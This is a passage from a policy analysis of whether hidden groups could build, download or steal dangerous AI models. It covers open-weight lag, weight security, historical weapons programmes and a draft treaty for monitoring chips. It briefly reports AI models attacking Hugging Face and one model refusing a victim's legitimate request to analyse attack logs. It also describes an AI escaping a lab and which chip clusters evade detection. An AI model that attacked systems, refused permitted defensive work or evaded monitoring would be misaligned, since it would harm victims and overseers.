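A hidden group could rent agents like these to make up for some of the engineers it lacks, if the agents' developer didn't notice or refuse. It would still need someone to choose the experiments and judge the results. According to 杨, Mirendil says its model is some way from improving itself without people, but thinks AI that speeds up AI research is getting closer.

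It is also unclear how much a fully automated researcher could do without many chips. Barnett worries that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress just by running, and running a model takes far less hardware than training it. But new methods have to be tested, and Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models do nothing for large ones. A group with a few dozen chips could therefore generate many ideas but have no way to find out which work at scale. Choosing experiments well would reduce this handicap but probably not remove it.

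The leading companies also benefit from automation, and they can run far more copies of the best models. They may keep the very best for themselves. In April 2026 Epoch AI described the gains from automation as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, but expected that to change within a few years. It warned that the leading companies' advantage in capability could then grow even if their advantage in compute stayed the same.

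### Catching up, or reaching a fixed level

A group can fall further behind the leaders every year and still become more dangerous. Suppose a hidden group can never use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model, while the largest frontier training runs grow fivefold a year from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In 4.2 years, the leaders' compute advantage grows from 500 times to over 400,000 times. But if training methods become three times as efficient each year and the group can learn them, it can by then train any model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today.

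How much a group's lag behind the leading developers matters depends on the harm. If a certain level of skill in biology is enough for a model to help someone cause a pandemic, the risk depends on when the group's model reaches that level, and a better model at Anthropic or Google doesn't by itself protect anyone. The delay still helps if governments use it, for instance to stockpile vaccines and tighten controls on the sale of biological materials. The lag matters more in hacking, because defenders can use stronger models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers with weaker ones exploit them.

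As long as the leading companies keep developing AI, they will almost certainly build superintelligence before a group with a thousandth of their compute does. By the time a hidden group could build it, the leaders' systems would either have already caused a disaster or be available to help prevent one. Small groups are therefore a minor concern today for anyone who mainly fears losing control of a superintelligence.

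But an international halt would stop the leaders from advancing, so a hidden group could eventually overtake them if methods kept improving. Barnett accepts that a halt lasting more than a few months would probably require governments to restrict AI research as well as training. He thinks algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse, so the restrictions would have to start early.

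## Whether a group can obtain a powerful model without training it

A group that can't afford to train a powerful model may still be able to run one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, according to Barnett, but a few chips are enough to run it. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive.

Sixteen H100 chips together have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold such a model. At the rental price assumed earlier of $2 an hour per chip, they would cost $32 an hour. Sixteen chips are plenty for a small team's work, but a group that wanted to attack thousands of targets at once would need far more. A cult could therefore do much less than a company that had the same weights and many more chips.

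Smaller models need even less hardware. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight model that fits on one server ten points below the top score on a widely used index, and the best that fits on a single chip 23 points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with frontier models within a year. So a group with very little money can expect to run a model about as good as the best from a year earlier.

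### How far behind the downloadable models are

The most capable models are closed: the developer keeps the weights, and customers use the model over the internet. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how much a user gives up by choosing an open-weight model. Raschka took each open-weight model's score on a common set of tests and found the first publicly available closed model to match or beat it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

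The figure depends partly on the day the lag is measured. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by one day each day after that because no better open-weight model appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Among earlier flagship models, Meta's Llama 3.1 started 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days, so there is no steady trend.

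Mozilla instead compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. It estimated that closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can, which puts open-weight models about 4.4 months behind.

The lag seems to be longer for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, and on simulated company networks where the model had to carry out a whole attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the networks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Epoch AI combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most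 of which test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. On that measure, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in October 2026.

| Measured by | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
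| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

A model that is only slightly behind on general tests can be much further behind on a particular skill. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind overall, but in a 32-step simulated attack it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. TechInformed reports that the government agencies that ran the test still judged it capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. None of the figures in the table covers biology, where a small group might do the most harm.

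Raschka counts the lag from the day the public could use a closed model, but companies often have a model for months before that, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, so the lag understates how long a capability existed before anyone could download a model that had it. But the lag may overstate how far behind a determined group is, because a group that has the weights can train the model further on the one skill it wants. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Its simulated networks also had no active defenders, so success there doesn't guarantee success against a real, well-defended company.

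Open-weight developers may keep up partly by training on closed models' answers, known as distillation. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling the leading American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The Decoder, a news site, suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. If so, companies with closed models could make open models lag further behind by protecting their answers better, though a copier with enough money can still buy many answers.

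### What developers can remove before release

A company that hosts its own model can monitor how people use it and shut out those who abuse it. Anthropic (2026) describes in a threat report the groups it caught misusing its hosted models between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic could not have seen this misuse if the groups had been running their own copies. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to build any limits into the model before publishing it.

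Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. In the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material included solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Kimi K3, the model that K3.1 Pro replaced, had solved 33.3%.

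The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. This is probably because much of hacking is ordinary programming, which Moonshot was trying to improve. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is also Kimi K3 with much more training, so it presumably kept Kimi K3's existing knowledge. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models could do. By its own figures it succeeded, because a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek scored higher, at 85.7%.

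AISI notes that people who have a model's weights can often easily undo training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model should be harder to undo, since someone would have to find that knowledge and teach it to the model. This is a real obstacle, though a much smaller one for a group with its own experts.

### Theft and leaks

A group that wants something better than the open-weight models could try to steal a closed one. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, interviewed 32 experts and defined five levels of security according to the attackers each could probably stop:

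- Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
- Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the leading state hackers.
- Level 5 should plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

The required number of independent layers of protection rises from two at level 3 to four at level 4 and eight at level 5. RAND said nobody could yet achieve level 5. The experts mostly agreed about the lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

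In 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly level 3. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post summarising the company's full report, is slightly less reassuring. It says Anthropic's protections are meant to stop criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies, but not states or sophisticated insiders. According to Anthropic, no frontier developer is secure against either.

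This is fairly reassuring about hidden groups, since level 3 is supposed to stop groups like them. They might still get the weights from an employee, or from a state that had stolen them. The known leaks were closer to these routes than to a break-in. RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The first was Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and the second was a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. In both cases the developer had shared the weights with outsiders it trusted, and a copy spread from there.

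A more recent incident at Anthropic shows why weights matter more than access. In April 2026 the company learned that contractors at firms labelling its data had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. One of these was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected partners because it was so good at hacking. The contractors could reach it for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the warning came from outside the company, that Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that nobody took any weights. Anyone who had copied the model's weights could have kept using it after Anthropic cut off access.

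Anthropic expects theft to become more tempting as companies check their customers more carefully and make their models harder to copy through distillation. But a group that can lawfully download a model three months behind the best has little reason to attempt a difficult theft. If governments banned companies from publishing weights, stealing them would become more attractive, so the ban would need to come with better security.

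### The case for open weights

Open weights also help people defend themselves. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse records of the attack with Anthropic's models. They refused, so it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead, according to *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026). Safeguards that block questions about attacks can easily block the victim's questions too. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, some security experts told Fortune (2026) that the world would be safer if every defender could use it.

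Researchers also need open weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's own. Hospitals and other organisations with private data can run an open-weight model without sending anything to its developer, who can't change or withdraw the model later. In a working draft on AI and security policy, ekr (2026) argues that the world needs open-weight models from trusted developers, because a model from an untrusted one might behave maliciously even on the user's own computer. ekr argues this despite judging that AI currently favours attackers over defenders.

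Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies, while drawing money and attention away from repairing weak computer systems. Forethought has a similar concern about a single AI project. Open weights are only a partial remedy, because a company with a million chips can do far more with a model than a town council that has downloaded the same one.

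Some of the most appealing uses don't need a frontier model. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, describes a Māori broadcaster building speech models for its own language and East African farmers diagnosing diseased cassava leaves on phones with no signal. A rule that applied only to the most dangerous models would affect neither. The hard cases are models that are good at finding flaws, which makes them useful to both defenders and attackers.

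### What a few months of warning are worth

The lag gives trusted defenders time, which AISI calls a short window, to repair software flaws with the help of a closed model before an open-weight one catches up. AISI also warns that its figures can't be used to predict how soon open-weight models will match a sudden jump in capability, such as the one it saw in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

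Attackers can still exploit a repaired flaw until people install the repair. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. The model was months behind the frontier, but it didn't have to discover the flaws because other people already had.

Four to seven months of warning is therefore useful to a company that updates its software within days, but much less useful to a hospital that takes years. It would usually be too little time to develop and distribute a new vaccine. The warning also depends on the best models staying closed. If a leading company published its best weights or had them stolen, there might be no warning.

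### What oversight of training misses

A government that watches only large training runs won't notice a group that downloads and runs a model. The international halt that Scher and colleagues drafted would let anyone keep the equivalent of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, roughly enough to run a model with a terabyte of weights. Barnett would let people keep running today's models because he doesn't consider them catastrophically dangerous. This gap in monitoring would matter if a more dangerous model leaked or was released.

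Adapting a model is also easy to miss because it can take little compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight in use for each token of text. The Marin project's model uses 23 billion weights at a time, so training it further on a billion tokens would take about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is about 1/20,000 of the compute used in Marin's original training run, and about 1/70 of the level at which the draft agreement would require monitoring.

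Barnett thinks that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor how people run AI as well as how they train it. They might have to inspect even small groups of chips, to detect forbidden work or to verify that the chips run only approved models. Ordering the developer to delete the model wouldn't be enough, because training leaves many copies on many machines and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that all of them are gone. He concludes that preventing the training of such a model would be far easier than containing it afterwards.

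A government unwilling to go that far could still act between training and release, when the developer may hold every copy of the model. It could test the model, require strong security and decide whether the developer may publish the weights. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would not have covered Moonshot or Z.ai.

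## What violent groups and states have done with other dangerous technologies

Nobody has yet used AI to cause a catastrophe, so both sides draw evidence from the history of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. People who fear hidden groups say that some of them want mass destruction and lack only the means. People who favour state control often argue that governments hold dangerous technology more safely. History supports the first claim for a handful of groups, and the second only in part. Governments have mostly refrained from using their worst weapons, but they have also had accidents, lied about them and lost control of the technology.

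### A cult with money and scientists

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, is the best evidence of what a rich and determined group can do. Shoko Asahara founded it as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s, and by 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Peter Bergen writes in the terrorism journal *CTC Sentinel* (2026) that the cult recruited scientists and had access to hundreds of millions of dollars in donations.

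At first Asahara predicted an apocalypse that his followers could avert. Later he taught that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. He seems to have begun teaching this last idea after the 1990 election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. Some of the cult's plans were fantasy. Members went to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's papers for an earthquake machine, and the cult bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium.

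Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme was a serious effort, but it failed completely. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the fullest account and draws on interviews with former members, some of them on death row. The man in charge had studied veterinary medicine and virology, but the work required experience with bacteria. The cult tried to use botulinum toxin and anthrax, but most likely never obtained a harmful strain of either bacterium. In 1990 it sprayed its product from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace, and nobody fell ill. One member fell into a vat of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms afterwards.

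In 1993 the cult tried again, this time from the roof of a building in a residential area. One member recalled that the pump "spouted like a whale", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). No people died, though some pets and birds may have. Asahara concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

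The cult had more success with sarin, a nerve gas. In June 1994 it used sarin to kill eight people in Matsumoto. On 20 March 1995 members released the gas on three Tokyo subway lines, killing 13 passengers and injuring more than 5,800, according to *Other Violent Incidents* by Japan's Ministry of Justice. Other counts give 14 deaths. The trains were less crowded than usual because the day fell between a Sunday and a public holiday.

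Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, attributed the difference between the two programmes largely to practical skill, because a biological weapon requires "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". The cult's organisation also held it back. Its leaders did most of the weapons work themselves, which kept the work secret but shut out members with useful skills. The leaders also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara.

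Bleek thinks the biological programme would have failed even with better luck, because the cult would have overcome one obstacle only to meet another. Danzig and colleagues note that the cult kept going after repeated failures and eventually killed people, and they treat failed attempts as a warning. Both readings fit the facts, but despite the cult's persistence, its biological programme was no more deadly in 1993 than in 1990, and it succeeded by switching to an easier weapon.

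### Six years of warnings

The police had many chances to stop Aum before the subway attack. In February 1989 its members strangled a follower who wanted to leave. That November they killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. An Aum badge turned up in the lawyer's home. Aum was a visible group. It had become a recognised religious body in 1989 and brought over 60 lawsuits in the next 18 months, according to Schreiber (2026) in *Could the Aum Supreme Truth's deadly attack on the Tokyo subway have been averted?*

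In 1990 police arrested three of the cult's leaders for fraud over a land purchase, without knowing that the cult was building a weapons plant on the land. In 1993 police took samples of the foul-smelling slime that had fallen on the neighbours of the anthrax site, but did not have them tested until after the subway attack.

The evidence against the cult became much stronger after Matsumoto. Within a month the local police had traced purchases of sarin ingredients to one of the cult's front companies. In October a detective disguised as a hiker collected soil near a cult building, and by mid-November government chemists had found sarin residue in it. The subway attack came four months later. According to a newspaper column quoted by Wittes (2011), *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, one reason for the delay was that no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas. The police were planning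 simultaneous raids, and Schreiber concludes that the cult attacked to pre-empt them.

This history supports a modest kind of state control. The police already had murders, complaints and a paper trail to investigate, so they did not need cameras around everyone's neck, as in Bostrom's imagined Panopticon. They needed a law against making the weapon and the will to act on what they knew. Even their half-hearted efforts did some good. After the arrests of 1990, the cult expected a raid, dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, and did not resume the work until 1992.

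### Forecasts that did not come true

Other groups have achieved less than Aum with these weapons. After the subway attack and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, several prominent people predicted that terrorists would cause a mass-casualty event with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, found that no such event had happened and judged the current threat "very low for all four" types of weapon.

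Leitenberg criticizes official assessments for modelling how a high-quality biological agent would spread over a city without asking which group could make one. Al-Qaeda gave its biological weapons work to a man whose relevant experience was running medical tests for the Malaysian army. He achieved nothing, and the group never had a dangerous strain of anthrax. Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, had far better conditions, with some 30,000 fighters at its height and more people under its rule than live in New York City. It produced poor-quality mustard gas, and Leitenberg found no reported deaths from it.

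A quarter of a century has passed without the predicted attack. If the chance of one had been 10% a year, the world would have had only about a 7% chance of getting through 25 years without one. At 1% a year, that chance would have been 78%. The record is therefore strong evidence against the alarming forecasts, but it does little to distinguish a yearly risk of 1% from one of 0.1%. A constant risk of 1% a year would still make an attack more likely than not over a century.

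Terrorists also have less reason to attempt an exotic weapon when simple ones work. In 2016, a gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub. Bergen points out that this was about ten times as many as the anthrax letters had killed. The FBI concluded that a leading biological weapons researcher had sent the letters.

Governments trying to prevent attacks can also do harm if their forecasts are wrong. The fear that Iraq might give weapons of mass destruction to al-Qaeda helped lead the United States to invade in 2003, but Iraq turned out not to have them. Bergen estimates that the invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. That is thousands of times as many people as terrorists have killed with chemical or biological weapons.

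Despite this history, Bergen thinks AI and new biological tools may now lower the barriers that stopped earlier groups. He cites a test of 27 AI models by Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit. Fifteen gave information about weapons of mass destruction that went beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave real help with making a weapon or planning an attack. In August 2026 Stanford scientists announced that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses, none of them harmful to people. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, and found that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives.

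None of these examples involves a terrorist with a working biological weapon. Designing new viruses still takes great expertise and special laboratories, and Boko Haram was using AI for ordinary bombings. Bergen says the present alarm feels less like hype because AI executives, not politicians, are raising it. That is a weak reason, since executives can also be mistaken and have products to sell. The test of 27 models is better evidence, although good answers may not be enough for someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

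### Whether terrorists could destroy humanity

Causing mass casualties is still far from causing human extinction. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) ask whether terrorists could cause extinction or a global collapse of civilisation. They consider who might want this and how it could happen, then roughly rate each route by the motive and ability it requires and how much it depends on circumstances. They don't calculate probabilities, and they call their ratings preliminary.

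On motive, they think it almost certain that a few of the world's eight billion people want to end humanity. But one person would find that very hard to do alone, and a group has to share the wish. They identify three sets of ideas that could unite such a group:

- a belief that destroying a corrupt world will bring a better one, as in Aum's case
- an extreme environmentalism that sees humans as a disease of the planet
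- a moral view that puts reducing suffering above everything else, and so might favour ending all life.

They know of no violent group that has adopted the last of these.

The most direct way for terrorists to cause a catastrophe is an attack, such as releasing an engineered germ or tricking states into a nuclear war. This would take extraordinary ability, but sabotage might take much less. Terrorists could disrupt a mission to deflect an asteroid or remove the safeguards around someone else's superintelligence, though they would succeed only if a disaster was already close. The response to a terrorist attack could also do harm. Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine a government hurriedly removing a superintelligence's safeguards to hunt down a terrorist group. They also warn that fear of further attacks could help a totalitarian government take hold.

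They judge the likelihood of terrorists causing such harm to be "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term". They are less definite about superintelligence. They put the immediate risk at zero because nobody has built one, and say the later risk depends on whether building one takes a huge data centre or only a laptop. Even if it takes a data centre, a radicalised employee might misuse it. Safety standards would help little, because terrorists would ignore them. Their assessment is therefore good evidence about the groups and tools of 2023, but it can't establish what would happen if the technology became much cheaper.

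The judgement is also fairly cautious, and it comes from someone who has been on the other side of the argument. Leitenberg names Gary Ackerman among those who publicised surveys of expert expectations during the years of alarm.

### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk leak

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and ratified it in 1975, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. It then secretly ran the world's largest biological weapons programme. The programme had 25,000 to 32,000 staff at its peak, in 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Wikiwand's *Soviet biological weapons program* gives a figure of up to 65,000. The Soviet Union stockpiled smallpox by the ton and planned to deliver some of its biological agents by long-range missile.

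In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 64 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory. After press reports of a disaster, they looked again at satellite images and intercepted signals and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks near a military site, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

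Outside scientists established the cause of the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from a military site to the edge of the city, and farm animals had died farther along the same line. The strip matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak, so the anthrax must have escaped into the air from the site.

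Secrecy made the accident deadlier. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that the military did not tell even the local health authorities what they were dealing with, and that doctors might have saved more lives had they known. Officials kept lying for over a decade. In 1990 the United States and Britain formally protested about the weapons programme, and the programme's own staff wrote the Soviet reply. When one of them delivered it to the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, he replied that "none of what is written here is true", according to a 2013 presentation by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland.

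President Boris Yeltsin later admitted to the programme and the accident, but outsiders still don't know how much of the programme Russia kept. Leitenberg and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas, quoted in FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, call the situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory".

### How state technology reaches other people

Dangerous technology can also leave a state programme through the people who work in it. The most damaging known case involved Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to a European uranium-enrichment company, and took the company's centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. Centrifuges enrich uranium, which is one of the hardest steps in making a nuclear bomb. Khan later ran Pakistan's enrichment programme and became a national hero.

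From the 1980s, A. Q. Khan and a network of businessmen in several countries sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya also received a nuclear weapon design. The trade came to light after the United States and its allies intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003. Khan confessed on television the next year, and Pakistan's president pardoned him. How much the Pakistani government had known is still disputed.

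All the network's known customers were states, so the case is not evidence that terrorists can buy a bomb. But it shows that a government can pay for a dangerous technology, guard it as a national secret, and still lose control of who gets it. A state-run AI project would face a worse version of this problem, because a thief could carry the weights out on a portable drive, leaving no shipments of parts to intercept.

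Leitenberg found two further leaks, both from Russia's chemical weapons programme. In the early 1990s a Russian general arranged for Syria to receive large quantities of ingredients for sarin. A chemist also passed a vial of an advanced nerve agent to a criminal gang, which used it to murder a businessman. But Leitenberg found no case in which people or materials from the much larger Soviet biological programme had reached terrorists, even though many scientists lost their livelihoods when the Soviet Union fell.

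If the FBI was right about who sent the American anthrax letters, they also came from inside a state programme. The attacker's employer had given him the training and the laboratory, so he did not have to overcome the obstacles that defeated Aum.

### Comparing groups with states

| Case | Who held the weapon | Deaths | Deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum's sarin attacks, 1994 and 1995 | A cult with about 10,000 members in Japan | 21 or 22 | Yes |
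| Anthrax letters, 2001 | A US government researcher, according to the FBI | 5 | Yes |
| Islamic State's mustard gas, from 2015 | An armed group ruling millions of people | None reported | Yes |
| Sverdlovsk leak, 1979 | The Soviet military | At least 64 | No |

One Soviet accident killed more than twice as many people as the three sets of attacks together. The table also leaves out the worst deliberate attacks by states. The United States dropped the only two atomic bombs used in war, and the Syrian government used sarin repeatedly in its civil war, killing hundreds of people in a single attack in 2013. If the virus that causes COVID-19 leaked from a Chinese state laboratory in Wuhan, that accident killed millions. Bergen takes no side on whether the virus leaked from a laboratory or spread from a market.

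States have had far more of these weapons than groups have, and for far longer, so they have had more opportunities for accidents. These totals therefore don't prove that states are more dangerous holders than groups would be. It is fairer to compare what each holder did with the weapons it had. The Soviet Union never launched its smallpox, though it had enough to kill enormous numbers of people, while Aum tried to use almost everything it made. If Aum had had the Soviet stockpile, it would very probably have killed many more people than any accident has.

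States have therefore been much better than groups like Aum at refraining from deliberate mass murder with these weapons, partly because an enemy can threaten their cities and leaders in return. Their record on preventing accidents and telling the truth about them is much weaker. This makes state control of AI more attractive to someone who fears terrorists than to someone who fears losing control of the AI itself. An AI system that escaped from a secret government laboratory could do great damage while officials denied that it existed.

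### How far the record carries over to AI

Aum's biological programme failed because it lacked hands-on skill and the right organism. AI could help a future cult develop the skill by answering questions as problems arose, but written instruction may not be enough. The head of Aum's programme had read about the laboratory technique he hoped to use. Leitenberg describes a researcher in a Japanese laboratory who struggled with the same technique for six months and then had to go abroad for training. An AI tutor may be more useful than a scientific paper but less useful than a teacher in the laboratory, and nobody knows how much of the missing skill it could supply.

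A group that wants to build or adapt a dangerous AI needs chips, which it can rent, and possibly a model it can download, but it doesn't need to grow anything. It would also avoid much of the risk of being caught while learning. Fox News' *Study*, a report on the CNAS findings, quotes the observation that "terrorists need time" for trial and error, and that this entails risk. Aum's experiments made a smell, left residue in the soil and alarmed the neighbours, who would notice very little if an experiment failed on a rented computer. But an AI group may face other obstacles, such as the cost of testing methods at large scale.

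The human weaknesses seem more likely to carry over to an AI project. A leader surrounded by flatterers would probably judge it as badly as Asahara judged his biological weapons program. Secrecy would still limit whom the group could recruit, though AI agents might now do some of the work for which Aum needed more experts.

There are also very few cases to learn from, and one unusual cult, Aum, is a weak basis for predicting what the next will do. Bleek knows of only two non-state attempts to make and spread an airborne biological weapon, Aum's and the anthrax letters. Reader's *Globally Aum* notes that Aum, one of Japan's smaller and less successful new religions, has had more global influence than any other in the modern era, mostly on security policy.

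The known cases are also not a fair sample. The Japanese authorities did not notice Aum's biological attacks in 1990 when they happened, and investigators learned the details only because the cult later killed people by other means and its members went to prison. A similar group that failed and then gave up might have escaped notice. If there were such groups, then more groups have wanted these weapons than the record suggests, and a larger share of them have failed. Secrecy also hides state accidents, and the world might never have heard of the one in Sverdlovsk if the wind had blown away from the city.

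The largest gap in the evidence concerns people who intend no harm. Researchers can study Aum and al-Qaeda because police and armies pursued them, seized their papers and questioned their members. When a start-up or volunteer project narrowly avoids a disaster, there are no victims and no trial, and the group has good reasons to keep quiet. Kallenborn and Ackerman mention a small biotechnology company, Tonix, that synthesised horsepox, a harmless relative of smallpox, in 2017. That case is public because the work was lawful and the company had nothing to hide. Nobody has counted the less careful projects, so there is no accident rate for small groups to compare with the rates for the Soviet military or the leading AI companies.

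## Whether governments could find and stop a hidden project

Neighbours would probably notice little of a hidden AI project, so governments would have to look for its chips, electricity supply and staff. The most detailed plan for doing so is the international halt that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025, mainly to stop companies and states from building superintelligence. It also gives an idea of how much governments could find out about smaller groups if they tried very hard. Scher and colleagues accept that governments aren't willing to try that hard today.

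### How the draft agreement would work

The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to hand over the code, the training data and an estimate of the computing involved. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the code could use only methods on an approved list. People could keep using existing models, many of which took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but nobody could use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

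An outsider can't see how many operations a training run has used, so the agreement relies on controlling chips. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside registered facilities would also cover chips joined by fast connections. Three servers with eight H100s each would be over the limit. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely for permitted work, such as running today's models.

Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a registered data centre. Barnett, one of the drafters, thinks this would be considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold, because few companies are involved in making them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. China is building a supply chain of its own, though. If inspectors couldn't track a factory's output, the factory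 would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips.

The agreement also includes measures meant to detect projects that these controls miss. Members would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, offer asylum to them and their families, and cancel any contract that forbade them to speak. A member could also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The country where the site is located would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

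The United States and China could each block these inspections at their own sites, because every inspection needs unanimous approval from the agreement's executive council, and at first they would be its only two members. The other country would still have satellites and spies, and would probably treat a refusal as a sign of cheating. A cult or a company has no veto, so the inspections would work better against non-state groups than against the two governments with the most chips.

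### Small clusters are slow but hard to find

Scher and colleagues rated how well different methods would find chip clusters of different sizes inside a country. Their estimates of training time assume that the chips use low-precision arithmetic, which is faster, and run at half their top speed.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registering it | Methods they consider very useful |
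|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Sales records, satellites, inspections, interviews |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Inspections, interviews, undercover operations, watching the black market |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Undercover operations, watching the black market |

They also consider compulsory reporting very useful for clusters of every size, although a terrorist group wouldn't report itself. The last target, two years, doesn't fit the text of the agreement, which gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the limit. But two years seems more realistic, given how hard the smallest clusters are to find.

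Electricity use explains much of this pattern. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. A facility of that size usually has its own substation and gives off a lot of heat. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car.

A hidden group would have to choose between speed and avoiding detection. Clusters of around 100 chips are the hardest for governments to deal with. Scher and colleagues think such clusters may be quite difficult to find, yet one could reach the banned level of training in four months.

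### What each signal can miss

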